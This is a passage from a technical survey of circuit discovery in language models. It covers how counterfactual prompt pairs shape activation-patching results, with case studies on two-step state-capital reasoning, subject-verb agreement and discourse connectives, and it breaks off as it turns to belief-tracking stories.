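Copying a passphrase requires little understanding of the surrounding text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that detection based on exact copying may miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the source. The passphrase results are therefore evidence about the effect of distance when the rule is simple, but provide little evidence about understanding a long passage.

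### Two steps in a short prompt

The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is short, but answering it takes two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. No rule of grammar connects Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues gave 50 questions of this type to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced the neurons behind its answers.

They used RelP without a counterfactual prompt. Instead of comparing a right answer with a wrong one, they scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the sum of the model's five highest logits. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question this left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

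- "Dallas" (two neurons), which respond to Houston and other places in Texas
- "Texas" (two neurons), which stand for the intermediate answer
- "state" (six neurons), for the general idea of a state
- "capital" (six neurons), for the general idea of a capital
- "say a capital" (four neurons), which push the output toward capital cities
- "say Austin" (three neurons), which push it toward that answer in particular.

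To test the groups, the team steered them, multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4:

$$v \leftarrow \alpha\, v(x).$$

Here $v(x)$ is a neuron's normal activation on the prompt $x$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ silences the neuron, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the sign of its activation. When the researchers suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model still answered with the capital of a state, but a different one, as one would expect if the model first identifies the state and then uses it to find the capital. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

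Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") on most of the 50 questions by scaling one neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal activation.

These results are good evidence for an intermediate step, but they come from a different kind of test than the agreement scores. The team chose the 23 neurons partly for their readable descriptions and chose a steering strength for each group. They did not report how much of the model's behavior would survive with only those neurons working. The count of 257 neurons is also not directly comparable to the roughly 200 that the same team found for agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, because the 257 come from a cutoff on contributions to a single prompt and the 200 from a faithfulness test over many prompts.

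The two-step pattern has been found in more than one model and with more than one kind of component. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that used learned features instead of neurons and found very similar steps in Claude Haiku and another closed model. *ADAG* also replaces the manual grouping and labelling with an automated procedure, and reports that this procedure recovers interpretable groups for the same questions.

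### Comparing the cases

| Case | Length | What determines the answer | Steps | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, original prompts (Yao and colleagues) | Short | Fixed rule | 1 | 18 neurons and one head give 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency |
| Agreement, WikiText (Yao and colleagues) | Up to about a dozen words between subject and verb | Fixed rule | 1 | The same circuit gives 73% and 82% |
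| Filler-gap, two clauses (Boguraev and colleagues) | One longer sentence | Mostly a fixed rule | 1 | One-clause directions lose their effect mid-sentence and regain some by the final verb |
| Passphrase (Bayram) | 1,024 to 4,096 tokens | Copying | 1 | 87 heads in OLMo-2 are necessary |
| State capitals (Arora and colleagues) | Short | Facts about the world | 2 | Steering five of six small neuron groups changes the top answer |

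A task can have a compact set of important components even if it spans a long distance or depends on meaning. The same is true of a task with two steps, at least when the prompt is short. None of these cases combines a long prompt, dependence on meaning and several steps, as a story about a character's beliefs does, so the difficulty could still come from combining them.

Two of the experiments vary length while keeping the task, model and method the same. One is the test with extra adjectives, which adds only two words. The other is a further experiment by Bayram on Qwen2.5, whose attention heads encode distance by rotating parts of their internal vectors at different speeds. The slowly rotating parts help distinguish distant positions. Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest of the 128 dimensions in each of the 30 strongest retrieval heads. Accuracy fell from 100% to 28% at 4,096 tokens, and to 22%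 at twice that length. The same heads still mattered in the longer context, and the model depended on these dimensions slightly more, though this comparison comes from one random seed.

Both experiments test components that the researchers had already selected. Neither repeats the search at each length to see whether the resulting circuit becomes larger or less faithful, which would test more directly whether length makes discovery harder.

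There is some reason to think that length alone could make circuit discovery harder. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the input. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of what made a neuron fire only in the first three layers. A window of eight tokens would cover all of a five-token prompt, but in a passage a neuron's activity may depend on text from several sentences earlier, so an explanation based on nearby words would miss part of the cause.

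A comparison across tasks does show a gap, but the tasks differ in several ways at once. When Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1, the average difference between the circuits and the full model was 0.01 for indirect-object identification and 0.15 for grade-school science questions, compared with 0.74 for randomly chosen circuits. The science questions require more knowledge and are multiple-choice. The average difference was 0.11 on a separate set of multiple-choice questions, so the answer format may account for much of the gap between tasks.

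## Building pairs of prompts that differ in one respect

Comparing tasks fairly requires equally good prompt pairs for each, but good pairs are much easier to write for subject-verb agreement than for a story. Adding one letter changes "The key to the cabinet" to "The keys to the cabinet", and these two prompts meet every condition for a usable pair. Only the subject's number changes, and the prompts match in length and in the role of each token. The correct answers are two different single tokens, and a competent model gets both right.

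Whether a pair of prompts meets the conditions on tokens depends on the model as well as the wording. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which should continue with a later year. GPT-2 small's tokenizer splits these years into two pairs of digits, and the model was right every time. Llama-3-8B scored 0%, presumably because its tokenizer groups the first three digits of a year into one token, so the token "17" was never followed by two more digits in its training data.

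Longer passages raise a harder problem than tokenization. Their sentences depend on one another, so changing a fact in one sentence can make the next one inconsistent with it.

### A three-sentence example

Consider an invented prompt:

> The bakery closes at noon. Rosa arrives at one and finds the door locked. She walks home with her basket

The right continuation is "empty" rather than "full". To find the components that compare the two times, a researcher needs a second prompt in which the bakery is still open when Rosa arrives. Replacing "noon" with "two" changes only one word, but the door is still locked, so the second sentence now conflicts with the first and the right answer is unclear. A model that relies on the locked door will answer "empty" to both prompts, and the logit difference may barely change.

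Changing "locked" to "open" as well makes the story coherent again, but the prompts now differ in two places. The model can answer both correctly without using the first sentence. Patching may then identify components that link "locked" with "empty" and miss the ones that compare times.

Removing the clue, so that Rosa "arrives at one and walks up to the door" in both versions, would make the pair cleaner. The closing time would then be the only difference, and the answer would depend on it. But the story would be harder and less natural. Ordinary stories tend to give the same information more than once, and a small model may fail without that repetition. The two prompts would also still require slightly different knowledge, because putting one before two requires only counting, while putting one o'clock after noon requires knowledge of how clocks work.

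Even with this repair, the closing time affects not just the basket but also whether Rosa is late, whether anyone serves her and whether she goes home disappointed. If the model represents any of these, their values also differ between the two runs, and patching them may change the answer. A second pair can narrow this down, for example by keeping the bakery's hours and moving Rosa's arrival from "one" to "ten". Components that matter in both pairs are better candidates for the comparison of times than those that matter only when the closing time changes. But this doubles the number of pairs and requires the model to get three prompts right instead of two. The second pair also cannot separate the basket from Rosa's disappointment, because the two change together in both pairs.

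The last difficulty is keeping both prompts the same length. If the new closing time is "half past two", every later word moves two places to the right, and "Rosa" in one prompt shares a position with "two" in the other. Using "half past ten" in the original prompt solves this, since only "ten" and "two" then differ. Across a whole dataset, however, every name, place and time needs a partner with the same number of tokens, which limits what the stories can be about. Researchers can instead match labeled spans of unequal length, or leave the facts unchanged and swap a connective such as "so" or "but".

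### Keeping only the prompts a model gets right

Researchers usually keep only the pairs for which the model answers both prompts correctly, which can remove most of the data. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) started with a test set of 5,600 rows of facts and kept only the 89 pairs for which Llama 3.2 1B predicted both the original and the counterfactual answer. The model is small, and a larger one would probably answer more pairs correctly.

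Requiring both prompts to have the same length also limits which pairs can be used. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put together 145 pairs of factual prompts from two existing collections. The prompts in each pair have the same number of GPT-2 tokens but different answers, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and the same phrase with Don Shula's name (football). Even on these selected prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of only 49.0%.

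Filtering also changes which behavior the circuit explains. In the bakery example, filtering would tend to keep stories whose wording reveals the ending and drop those that require comparing the times. The resulting circuit could be faithful on every remaining prompt and still explain little about the comparison.

Keeping the model's errors in the data solves only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also looked for circuits on multiple-choice science questions. Gemma 2 2B answered 430 of the 1,119 questions used in the search incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the edges gave the same answer as the model on 80.3% of test questions that the model got right, but on only 54.4% of those it got wrong. When they gave errors half of the total weight in a search on indirect-object prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on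 correct answers.

On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers but only 54.9% of its errors. Part of this gap arises because the model's top two options tended to be closer together when it made errors. Among correct answers where the top two options were about as close, the circuit matched only 46.7%. Filtering for correct answers therefore also favors confident ones, which may be easier for a circuit to reproduce.

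### How the counterfactual decides which components appear

Patching can find only components whose values differ between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them picks out components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that detect a political leader or make the answer a country, even if the model needs them, because they behave the same way in both runs.

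The guide also lists several counterfactuals for indirect-object prompts. The table adapts four of them to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Names in the counterfactual, in order | Effect on the answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | Changes to John, the second name | The right name and its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | Changes to John, the first name | The right name but not its position |
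| Mary, John, Alice | No name repeats, so the rule gives no answer | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | No name repeats, and all the names are new | All the relevant components |

The guide recommends narrow changes when searching for components and wide ones when checking a finished circuit.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice matters in GPT-2 small. They patched clean values into the counterfactual run one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They first replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses the answer. With the logit difference as the metric, patching detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers, which copy the answer. They then left the second "John" alone and replaced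 the first two names with unrelated ones. Patching now detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads.

The first change keeps both names available and alters only which one repeats, so it works well for finding heads that carry the repetition signal. The second change removes "Mary" from the prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head then probably does little, because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. Someone who tried only one of these changes would have missed either most of the name movers or all of the S-inhibition heads.

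The choice of counterfactual can also cause a metric to miss some components. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the probability of the original answer fell to about 0.0005. It could hardly fall further, so measuring probability missed both negative name movers, the heads that lower the correct name's score, although measuring the logit difference still detected them.

The choice of counterfactual sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looked for circuits that detect repeated segments in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences instead of text. Different counterfactuals produced circuits with the same core components, though some circuits were larger. The paper concludes that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. But detecting repeats is a narrow task with a clear rule, so the result may not extend to prompts where one change alters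 several inferences.

Benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing the choice of counterfactual in advance. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), MIB assigns a counterfactual to each prompt so that evaluations are consistent. This makes methods easier to compare, but their ranking is specific to those counterfactuals.

### Several counterfactuals for one pronoun

Winobias, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, shows how hard the choice becomes when the answer depends on meaning. In one of its sentences, "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" is the doctor, although the stereotype points to the nurse. Haklay and colleagues added "The pronoun she refers to the" and had Llama-3-8B supply the next word. There are at least four natural ways to change this prompt:

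| Change | Right answer | Stereotyped answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | doctor | nurse |
| "He" for "she" | doctor | doctor |
| Doctor and nurse trade places | nurse | nurse |
| Both of these changes | nurse | doctor |
| "Might like them" for "had too many of them" | nurse | nurse |

Changing the pronoun doesn't change the right answer, so patching would mainly trace the stereotype. Swapping the professions reverses the right answer but also changes which profession comes first. The last change is the closest to a purely semantic one because it keeps the people and the pronoun and changes only the reason, but it also makes the sentence two words shorter.

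Such a pair would also fail the accuracy condition in most cases. Llama-3-8B was right on only 34.5% of prompts like the original and chose the stereotyped profession on 64.8%, so it could answer both prompts correctly in at most about a third of such pairs. Haklay and colleagues wanted to find the components behind the bias, so they reversed the usual filtering and kept only prompts on which the model gave the stereotyped wrong answer.

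They replaced activations with averages over 16 examples covering all combinations of pronoun and stereotype, because they thought any single counterfactual would isolate only a part of the circuit tied to a particular bias. They considered the averages more likely to recover everything the model uses to resolve the pronoun, but they present this as a reason for the design, not a finding.

### Templates and other ways to repair a pair

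Templates can produce pairs that meet the conditions even for multi-step reasoning. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) generates pairs by changing the value of a fact or the definition of a rule while preserving the format and length. The change makes a different token correct at one chosen step, such as the selection of a premise. The CausalToM stories about characters' beliefs also use templates.

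However, a circuit found this way may depend on the template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written in various templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The template also mattered for indirect-object identification and for completing a later year. If phrasing matters for a prompt as short as "The book on the table", we have little reason to expect one story template to represent stories in general.

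Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same. The circuits they found differed in structure but largely worked on one another's prompts. Testing a circuit on a second template is therefore more informative than comparing lists of edges.

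A language model can write pairs in more varied wording than a template allows, and it can fix contradictions like the locked door as it writes. But each fix adds another difference between the prompts, and someone still has to check the token counts, roles and answers. Haklay and colleagues (2025) had language models do a related task, dividing prompts into labeled spans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met their standard for valid output, while Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not. Current models would probably do better.

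Some repairs relax one of the conditions instead:

- **Distinct one-token answers.** *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) adds the same five answer options to both prompts of a factual pair, so that the next tokens clearly differ. This turns recall into multiple choice, and the circuit may then include components that read the options.
- **A known right answer.** For open-ended text, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses the model's own response as the target. The replacement values come from a run in which blank padding tokens stand in for the response. This finds components needed to reproduce the whole response, which is a much broader target than a single fact.
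- **Equal length.** *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares reasoning under prompts of different lengths by matching positions in the model's response. Patching two selected groups of tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference in output for a Gemma 4 model and 19.3% for a DeepSeek model. These effects were consistently larger than for random tokens, but most of the difference remained unexplained.

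### Noise and averages in place of a second prompt

Adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words removes the need for a matching prompt. Meng and colleagues used this method to study factual recall, and Zhang and Nanda later compared it with replacing the key words with similar ones. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers stand out two to five times as strongly as word replacement did. On some arithmetic prompts in GPT-J, word replacement gave the sharper result. On a task where GPT-2 small had to complete a year later than one given in the prompt, the two methods detected mostly different attention heads.

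Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training. In indirect-object prompts, adding noise to the repeated name made the name movers split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21) instead of concentrating on the right one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with all of it after a word replacement. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words, and using noise only when tokens do not line up or no similar word exists. Both problems are common in passages, which makes good pairs harder to write and noise, the less reliable method, more tempting.

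Averages are a milder alternative, but they may still require counterfactual prompts. Li and Subramani, for example, reran their main experiments with averages taken over the counterfactual inputs. Averages can also make the search less accurate. Arora and colleagues list MIB results for Llama 3.1 in which the mean gap between the circuits and the full model was 0.15 when EAP used an average baseline and 0.08 when it used counterfactual values. The gaps were 0.28 and 0.11 on the easier science questions, but 0.20 and 0.18 on the harder ones. The tests filled in counterfactual values for every method, which may have favored circuits found with the same kind of value.

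### Attribution without pairs

Arora and colleagues went further and removed the counterfactual prompt from the search. They point out that real text doesn't come in templates, and that for many behaviors researchers have no hypothesis from which to build pairs. For a neuron with activation $v(x)$ on the clean prompt and $v(x')$ on the counterfactual, the paired and unpaired RelP scores are

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v} \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

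Here $m$ is the logit difference, and the gradient comes from RelP's simplified version of the model. The unpaired score measures a neuron's activation from zero instead of from its value on the other prompt. Two invented neurons show what this changes:

| Neuron | Activation on "key" | Activation on "keys" | Gradient | Paired score | Unpaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
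| B | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neuron A makes "is" more likely whatever the subject, while neuron B responds to the subject's number. Neuron A ranks first under the unpaired score but is left out under the paired score. Both neurons help the model produce "is", but only B helps explain why the model produces "is" for some subjects and "are" for others.

The team tested the unpaired method on the same four kinds of agreement sentence in Llama 3.1 8B. The search used only the original prompt from each of the 300 training pairs, while the evaluation stayed the same. MLP neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other components tested, at similar faithfulness. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, an older method that took ten backward passes per prompt, compared with one for RelP. Both results held when the team set ablated neurons to zero instead of to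 their average values. The team presents these results as curves across circuit sizes, and its figure of about 200 neurons comes from the paired version.

This is good evidence that the search can work without counterfactual prompts on agreement. But the prompts still came from templates, and the evaluation compared the right verb's score with its counterfactual's. A story without a clear alternative ending has no second answer to use in that comparison. The team's work on state capitals didn't need one, but it also didn't produce a faithfulness score.

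## Circuits for discourse relations between clauses

In the bakery story, changing one fact upset the others. Swapping a connective such as "so" for "but" avoids this, because only the link between the facts changes. Linguists call this link a discourse relation. "So" marks a result, "but" marks a contrast, and "for example" marks an instance of something more general. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan used swaps like this and found circuits of only about 200 edges for relations that join two whole clauses. This seems to count against the idea that longer, more semantic tasks need large circuits, though how strongly depends on how they set up the task.

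### Choosing between two continuations

"Bob is hungry, so" has many good endings, which leaves no single pair of answers to compare. Miao and Kan therefore put two endings in the prompt. The prompt is an instruction to finish the discourse with either "he goes to the canteen" or "the canteen is closed", followed by "Bob is hungry, so". The first ending is right. The counterfactual prompt changes only "so" to "but", which makes the second ending right.

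In Miao and Kan's illustration of the task, the probability of "he" is 0.9 higher than the probability of "the" after "so", and 0.8 lower after "but". Copying an activation from the "so" run into the "but" run raises the difference from −0.8 to −0.7. Miao and Kan use edge attribution patching (EAP) to estimate this effect for every edge, then rank the edges by its absolute size, averaged over examples of one relation.

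Both options appear in both prompts, so the two prompts mention the same people, places and events. The design also uses the same format for every relation, from "because" to "in other words".

### Where the examples come from

The first clauses and original continuations come from four collections of English text in which linguists have labelled the discourse relations. The collections follow three theories of discourse.

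| Collection | Kind of text | Relations | Prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDTB | *Wall Street Journal* articles | 13 | 11,843 |
| GDTB | Texts from the GUM corpus, which covers many genres | 12 | 5,253 |
| GUM-RST | GUM texts, labelled under another theory | 17 | 6,805 |
| SDRT | Chat between players of the board game Catan | 10 | 3,853 |

For each relation, Miao and Kan chose five connectives that signal other relations and had GPT-4o-mini write a continuation to fit each one. In one newspaper sentence, Robert S. Ehrlich resigns as chairman, president and chief executive. The original sentence then contrasts this with his staying on as a director and consultant. For "so", GPT-4o-mini wrote instead that the company faced leadership challenges.

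This produced 27,754 pairs. One of the researchers checked 40 of them and judged them all valid. The first author also wrote 65 continuations by hand, five for each PDTB relation, and the circuits recovered the model's behaviour on these in much the same way.

The machine-written continuations are plainer than the originals, partly because GPT-4o-mini was told to make each relation as obvious as possible. It was also told to use negation or another sign of contrast when the connective signalled a comparison. A model might therefore learn to match "but" with whichever option sounds negative, such as "the canteen is closed", without using the information that Bob is hungry. The 40 checks confirmed that the continuations made sense, but they could not rule out this shortcut.

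### Teaching GPT-2 the task

Miao and Kan chose GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, because its memory use was manageable. The model could not do the task, so they trained it in two stages. They first taught it the format by having it choose between a clause's real continuation and a mismatched one. They then trained it on the task itself with half of the PDTB data, and kept that half out of the circuit experiments.

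| Model | Accuracy, original connective | Accuracy, substitute connective | Logit difference, original | Logit difference, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the format | 46% | 58% | −0.61 | 2.01 |
| After learning the task | 80% | 80% | 7.07 | 6.59 |

After the first stage, the model tended to favour the machine-written option under both connectives. A rough calculation separates this preference, $b$, from the model's sensitivity to the connective, $s$:

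$$s - b = -0.61, \qquad s + b = 2.01, \qquad \text{so } s = 0.70 \text{ and } b = 1.31.$$

After training on the task, the same calculation gives $s = 6.83$ and $b = -0.24$, so the effect of the connective increased almost tenfold. The circuits therefore describe a behaviour that GPT-2 medium learned mostly from training done for the experiment, and they may reveal little about how a model handles "so" and "but" after ordinary training.

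### A compact circuit

For each relation, Miao and Kan searched for a circuit on 32 examples and tested it on 32, then repeated this five times with different samples. Unlike most studies, they kept the examples that the model got wrong. The test starts from the counterfactual prompt and replaces more and more edges with their values from the original run, in order of rank. Averaged over the 13 PDTB relations, the results were:

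| Edges replaced | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| The relation's own circuit | About 90% with about 200 edges |
| A circuit merged from a family of similar relations | The same, though lower with fewer edges |
| The indirect-object circuit from Wang and colleagues, rebuilt in this model | Levels off near 50% |
| Random edges | Almost no recovery below 200 edges, and improvement only after 1,000 |

Two hundred edges are about 0.2% of the model's connections. GPT-2 large, trained in the same way, reached high scores with even fewer. The comparison with random edges shows that the result depends on which 200 connections are replaced.

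These averages combine relations with different results. The circuits for "because" and "so" scored lower than the others, and the merged circuit for the two matched or outperformed each relation's own circuit. Miao and Kan suggest that the model finds these relations difficult, and that the separate circuits may overfit their 32 examples. For "and" and "in other words", the indirect-object circuit did about as well as the relation's own circuit or better. They take this to mean that these relations are easier. The indirect-object and discourse tasks may also share a step, since both require the model to choose between two candidates earlier in the prompt and copy one of them.

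### Transfer between relations and collections

The circuits for any two PDTB relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges, while two random sets of that size would share fewer than one on average. The indirect-object circuit shared only about 20 edges with the PDTB circuits. Some of the common edges may handle the format, for example by finding the listed options, rather than discourse.

Miao and Kan also tested each relation's circuit on the other 12 relations. The number of shared edges did not correlate with how well a circuit transferred (r = −0.007), but they point out that the overlaps fell within a narrow range, which makes a correlation hard to detect. When they applied PDTB circuits to GDTB, higher overlap correlated with better transfer (r = 0.44).

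With about 200 edges, the PDTB circuits did nearly as well on the other three collections as circuits found on those collections. Transfer was weakest for the Catan chats, where the PDTB circuits reached only 50% after 100 edges. The chats contain exclamations and clipped sentences that are rare in newspapers. For example, one player explains an offer of clay by writing "think clay is in abundance this game", which leaves out the subject of "think". The PDTB circuits lacked some edges that helped with such cases, including one from the token embeddings to the first MLP block.

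Miao and Kan conclude that language models may have a shared representation of discourse relations across the different theories. The transfer results are good evidence that the circuits work on other kinds of text, but weaker evidence that the representation is shared across theories. The model never sees the theories' labels, which the researchers translated into PDTB's categories to choose the connectives. They also used the same prompt format and the same model to write the continuations.

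### Overlap with simpler language tasks

To find out what the circuits might be made of, Miao and Kan searched for circuits for five simpler skills, using short prompts that each call for one word:

- **Antonymy:** "The sky was bright, far from" should continue with "dark".
- **Synonymy:** "The musician composed a tune, a catchy" should continue with "melody".
- **Negation:** "He expected an easy task, but it was" should continue with "not".
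- **Modality:** "To stay healthy and fit, you" should continue with "should".
- **Coreference:** "Lisa loves painting, and" should continue with "she".

In all four collections, the discourse circuits shared the most edges with the modality circuit and the fewest with the coreference circuit. The coreference circuit overlapped most with the circuits for relations that expand on the first clause, where both clauses are often about the same person or thing. The differences between relations were modest, since each skill's weakest overlap was at least 60% of its strongest. In the lower layers, every edge in the discourse circuits also belonged to a circuit for one of the five skills. The edges found only in the discourse circuits mostly ran from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20.

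Miao and Kan interpret this as lower layers handling general linguistic features and higher layers handling discourse. That is plausible, but overlap only shows that two tasks use the same connections, which may carry different information in each task. The prompts also don't isolate the skills very well, since the negation example contains "but", one of the discourse connectives, and "you should" could just be a common phrase.

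### How much of the task the circuit covers

The connective is the last word of the prompt, which limits what patching can find. GPT-2 computes the activations at each position only from the tokens up to that position. The activations through "Bob is hungry" are therefore identical in the two runs, and any component that works only on that text gets an EAP score of zero.

At the connective, attention heads can use information the model has already computed about the options and the first clause. The circuit can include these heads, but not the components that computed that information. For example, the canteen appears in the prompt before Bob's hunger, so the model may connect the two before it reaches "so", and patching would miss that step. Although the prompt contains several clauses, the comparison covers only the computation at the end, much as in a short agreement prompt.

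The longer connectives complicate this because the two prompts no longer line up token by token. "So" is one token and "in other words" is three.

The score also covers only part of each continuation. The paper defines it as the difference between the logits of the two answers, and its illustration compares only their first words, "he" and "the". This is a reasonable shortcut, because once the model has produced "he", it can copy the rest of the option from the prompt. But the score then depends on how the options begin. In one GDTB pair, "The best thing" and "the uncomfortable seating", the first words differ only in capitalization. If both options began with exactly the same word, the score would be zero whichever option the model favored.

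The values the researchers insert raise a larger problem. According to the paper's equations, they come from the full model's run on the original prompt. The paper also mentions averaging over a batch, but its batches held one prompt each, so the average would be that prompt's own value. *how to do patching fast*, a guide to the software that Miao and Kan used, describes the same procedure. The software stores each component's output during a run on the other prompt, then inserts the stored values edge by edge.

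An edge from layer 19 therefore carries the results of everything the full model did in the first 19 layers, including steps outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues, who wrote the software, warn that this kind of test lets information from the clean prompt pass through edges outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues prevent this by running the clean prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit.

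GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. These and the token embeddings all feed directly into the output, so replacing those 409 edges with their values from the "so" run would reproduce that run's output exactly. The set would score 100% but reveal nothing about how the model chose the answer. Unlike this set, the circuits that Miao and Kan found include many edges between earlier layers, but the test doesn't check whether those edges produce what the later ones carry. The 200 edges are enough to transfer the model's choice from one run to another, but this doesn't show that they can compute that choice on their own.

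The plain ratio that Miao and Kan use for faithfulness, by contrast, makes the circuits look slightly worse than the normalised formula would. With the finished model's average logit differences, the scores convert roughly as follows:

| State of the model | Logit difference | Plain ratio | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges replaced | −6.59 | −93% | 0% |
| No preference between the options | 0.00 | 0% | 48% |
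| Level reached by the indirect-object circuit | 3.54 | 50% | 74% |
| Level reached by the relation's own circuit | 6.36 | 90% | 95% |

The conversion matters most for the indirect-object circuit. Miao and Kan argue that its score of about 50% shows it lacks the skills discourse requires. On the normalised scale, the circuit moves the model about three-quarters of the way, and on average the model then favours the right option. A circuit for a task that involves no discourse relation can therefore reverse the model's answer when its edges carry values from the full model.

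The choice of connectives may also have let the model answer without comparing the clauses. The human-written option is always correct after an original connective, and the machine-written option is always correct after a substitute. The published template also lists the human-written option first. A model could tell the options apart by their style or order and learn which kind is usually correct after each connective. For example, "and" is never used as a substitute, so the human-written option is always the correct choice after it. If all 13 relations were equally common, this strategy would be correct about 70% of the time.

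The trained model cannot have relied on this strategy alone. Because "so" appears more often as a substitute than as an original connective, the strategy would fail whenever "so" was the original, but accuracy was around 80% for most relations. It was above 90% for "and", which Miao and Kan attribute to "and" being the default way to continue a text. Shuffling the options and having the same writer produce both would show how much the strategy contributes to accuracy.

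In a side experiment without connectives, Miao and Kan used 100 pairs of sentences whose relation was unclear, such as "Girls like math" followed by "Boys like sports". They filled each circuit with values from an unrelated sentence and measured how far the output shifted toward that sentence. The contrast circuits caused the steepest shift, and the circuit for "and" had little effect. Miao and Kan see this as evidence that the model may tend to treat such pairs as contrasts. However, some circuits may carry the unrelated sentence's content to the output better than others, whatever relation the model assigns to the pair.

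### Connectives in models without task training

Larger models can handle a similar contrast without special training. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) studied "so" and "yet" in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models filled the blank in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ____ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 0.96 on F1 (a measure of accuracy) and Mistral scored 0.80.

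Their design requires the models to combine the connective with the meaning of the first clause. When the first clause is "John studied hard", the correct answer after "so" is "able", but when it is "She breaks rules", the correct answer is "unable". Adding "not" changes the answer back to "able", as in "She did not break rules, so she was able to join the team." The task is still narrow, since it has only two possible answers and the researchers' test set contained 30 examples.

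Here the connective comes in the middle of the sentence, so patching can also show how its effect moves through the prompt. Replacing attention outputs at "so" or "yet" changed Llama's answer only in the early and middle layers. At the prompt's last token, later layers mattered, and replacing a layer's whole output flipped the answer at around layer 15 of 32. This suggests that the model passes the relevant information from the connective to the end of the prompt in its middle layers. Some layers also pushed toward "able" or "unable" regardless of which was correct, so part of what patching finds may concern these two words and not the discourse relation.

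Bhattacharyya and Wein then used EAP and EAP-IG to find the 1,000 most important edges under different conditions:

| Comparison | Shared edges |
|---|---|
| Prompts with and without worked examples, positive verbs ("studied") | 51% |
| Prompts with and without worked examples, negative verbs ("breaks") | 33.9% |
| Positive and negative verbs, no worked examples | 60.8% |
| Positive and negative verbs, with worked examples | 79.4% |

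Adding worked examples to the prompt changed the edges more than changing the kind of verb did, even though changing the verb reverses the right answer. Prompt format may therefore account for much of a discourse circuit, which is also a concern for Miao and Kan's listed options. Bhattacharyya and Wein compared the edges but did not test how much of the models' behaviour those edges preserve, so it is unclear whether a model without task training has a compact circuit for "so" and "yet".

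## Locating components for reasoning over stories, rules and passages

To follow information from one clause to another, researchers have to change something before Miao and Kan's final connective while keeping the passage coherent. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this with short stories about what characters believe, which are similar to the story about Anna's keys but simpler.

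### Stories that survive editing

Many tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, already existed for language models. But their designers wanted to measure accuracy, and most of the tests lacked counterfactual versions or were too hard for the models. Only one dataset, BigToM, avoided both problems, and even its stories could stop making sense when one fact changed. In one story, opening a gate releases floodwater. If the gate stays closed, the rest of the story no longer makes sense, as with the locked door in the bakery example.

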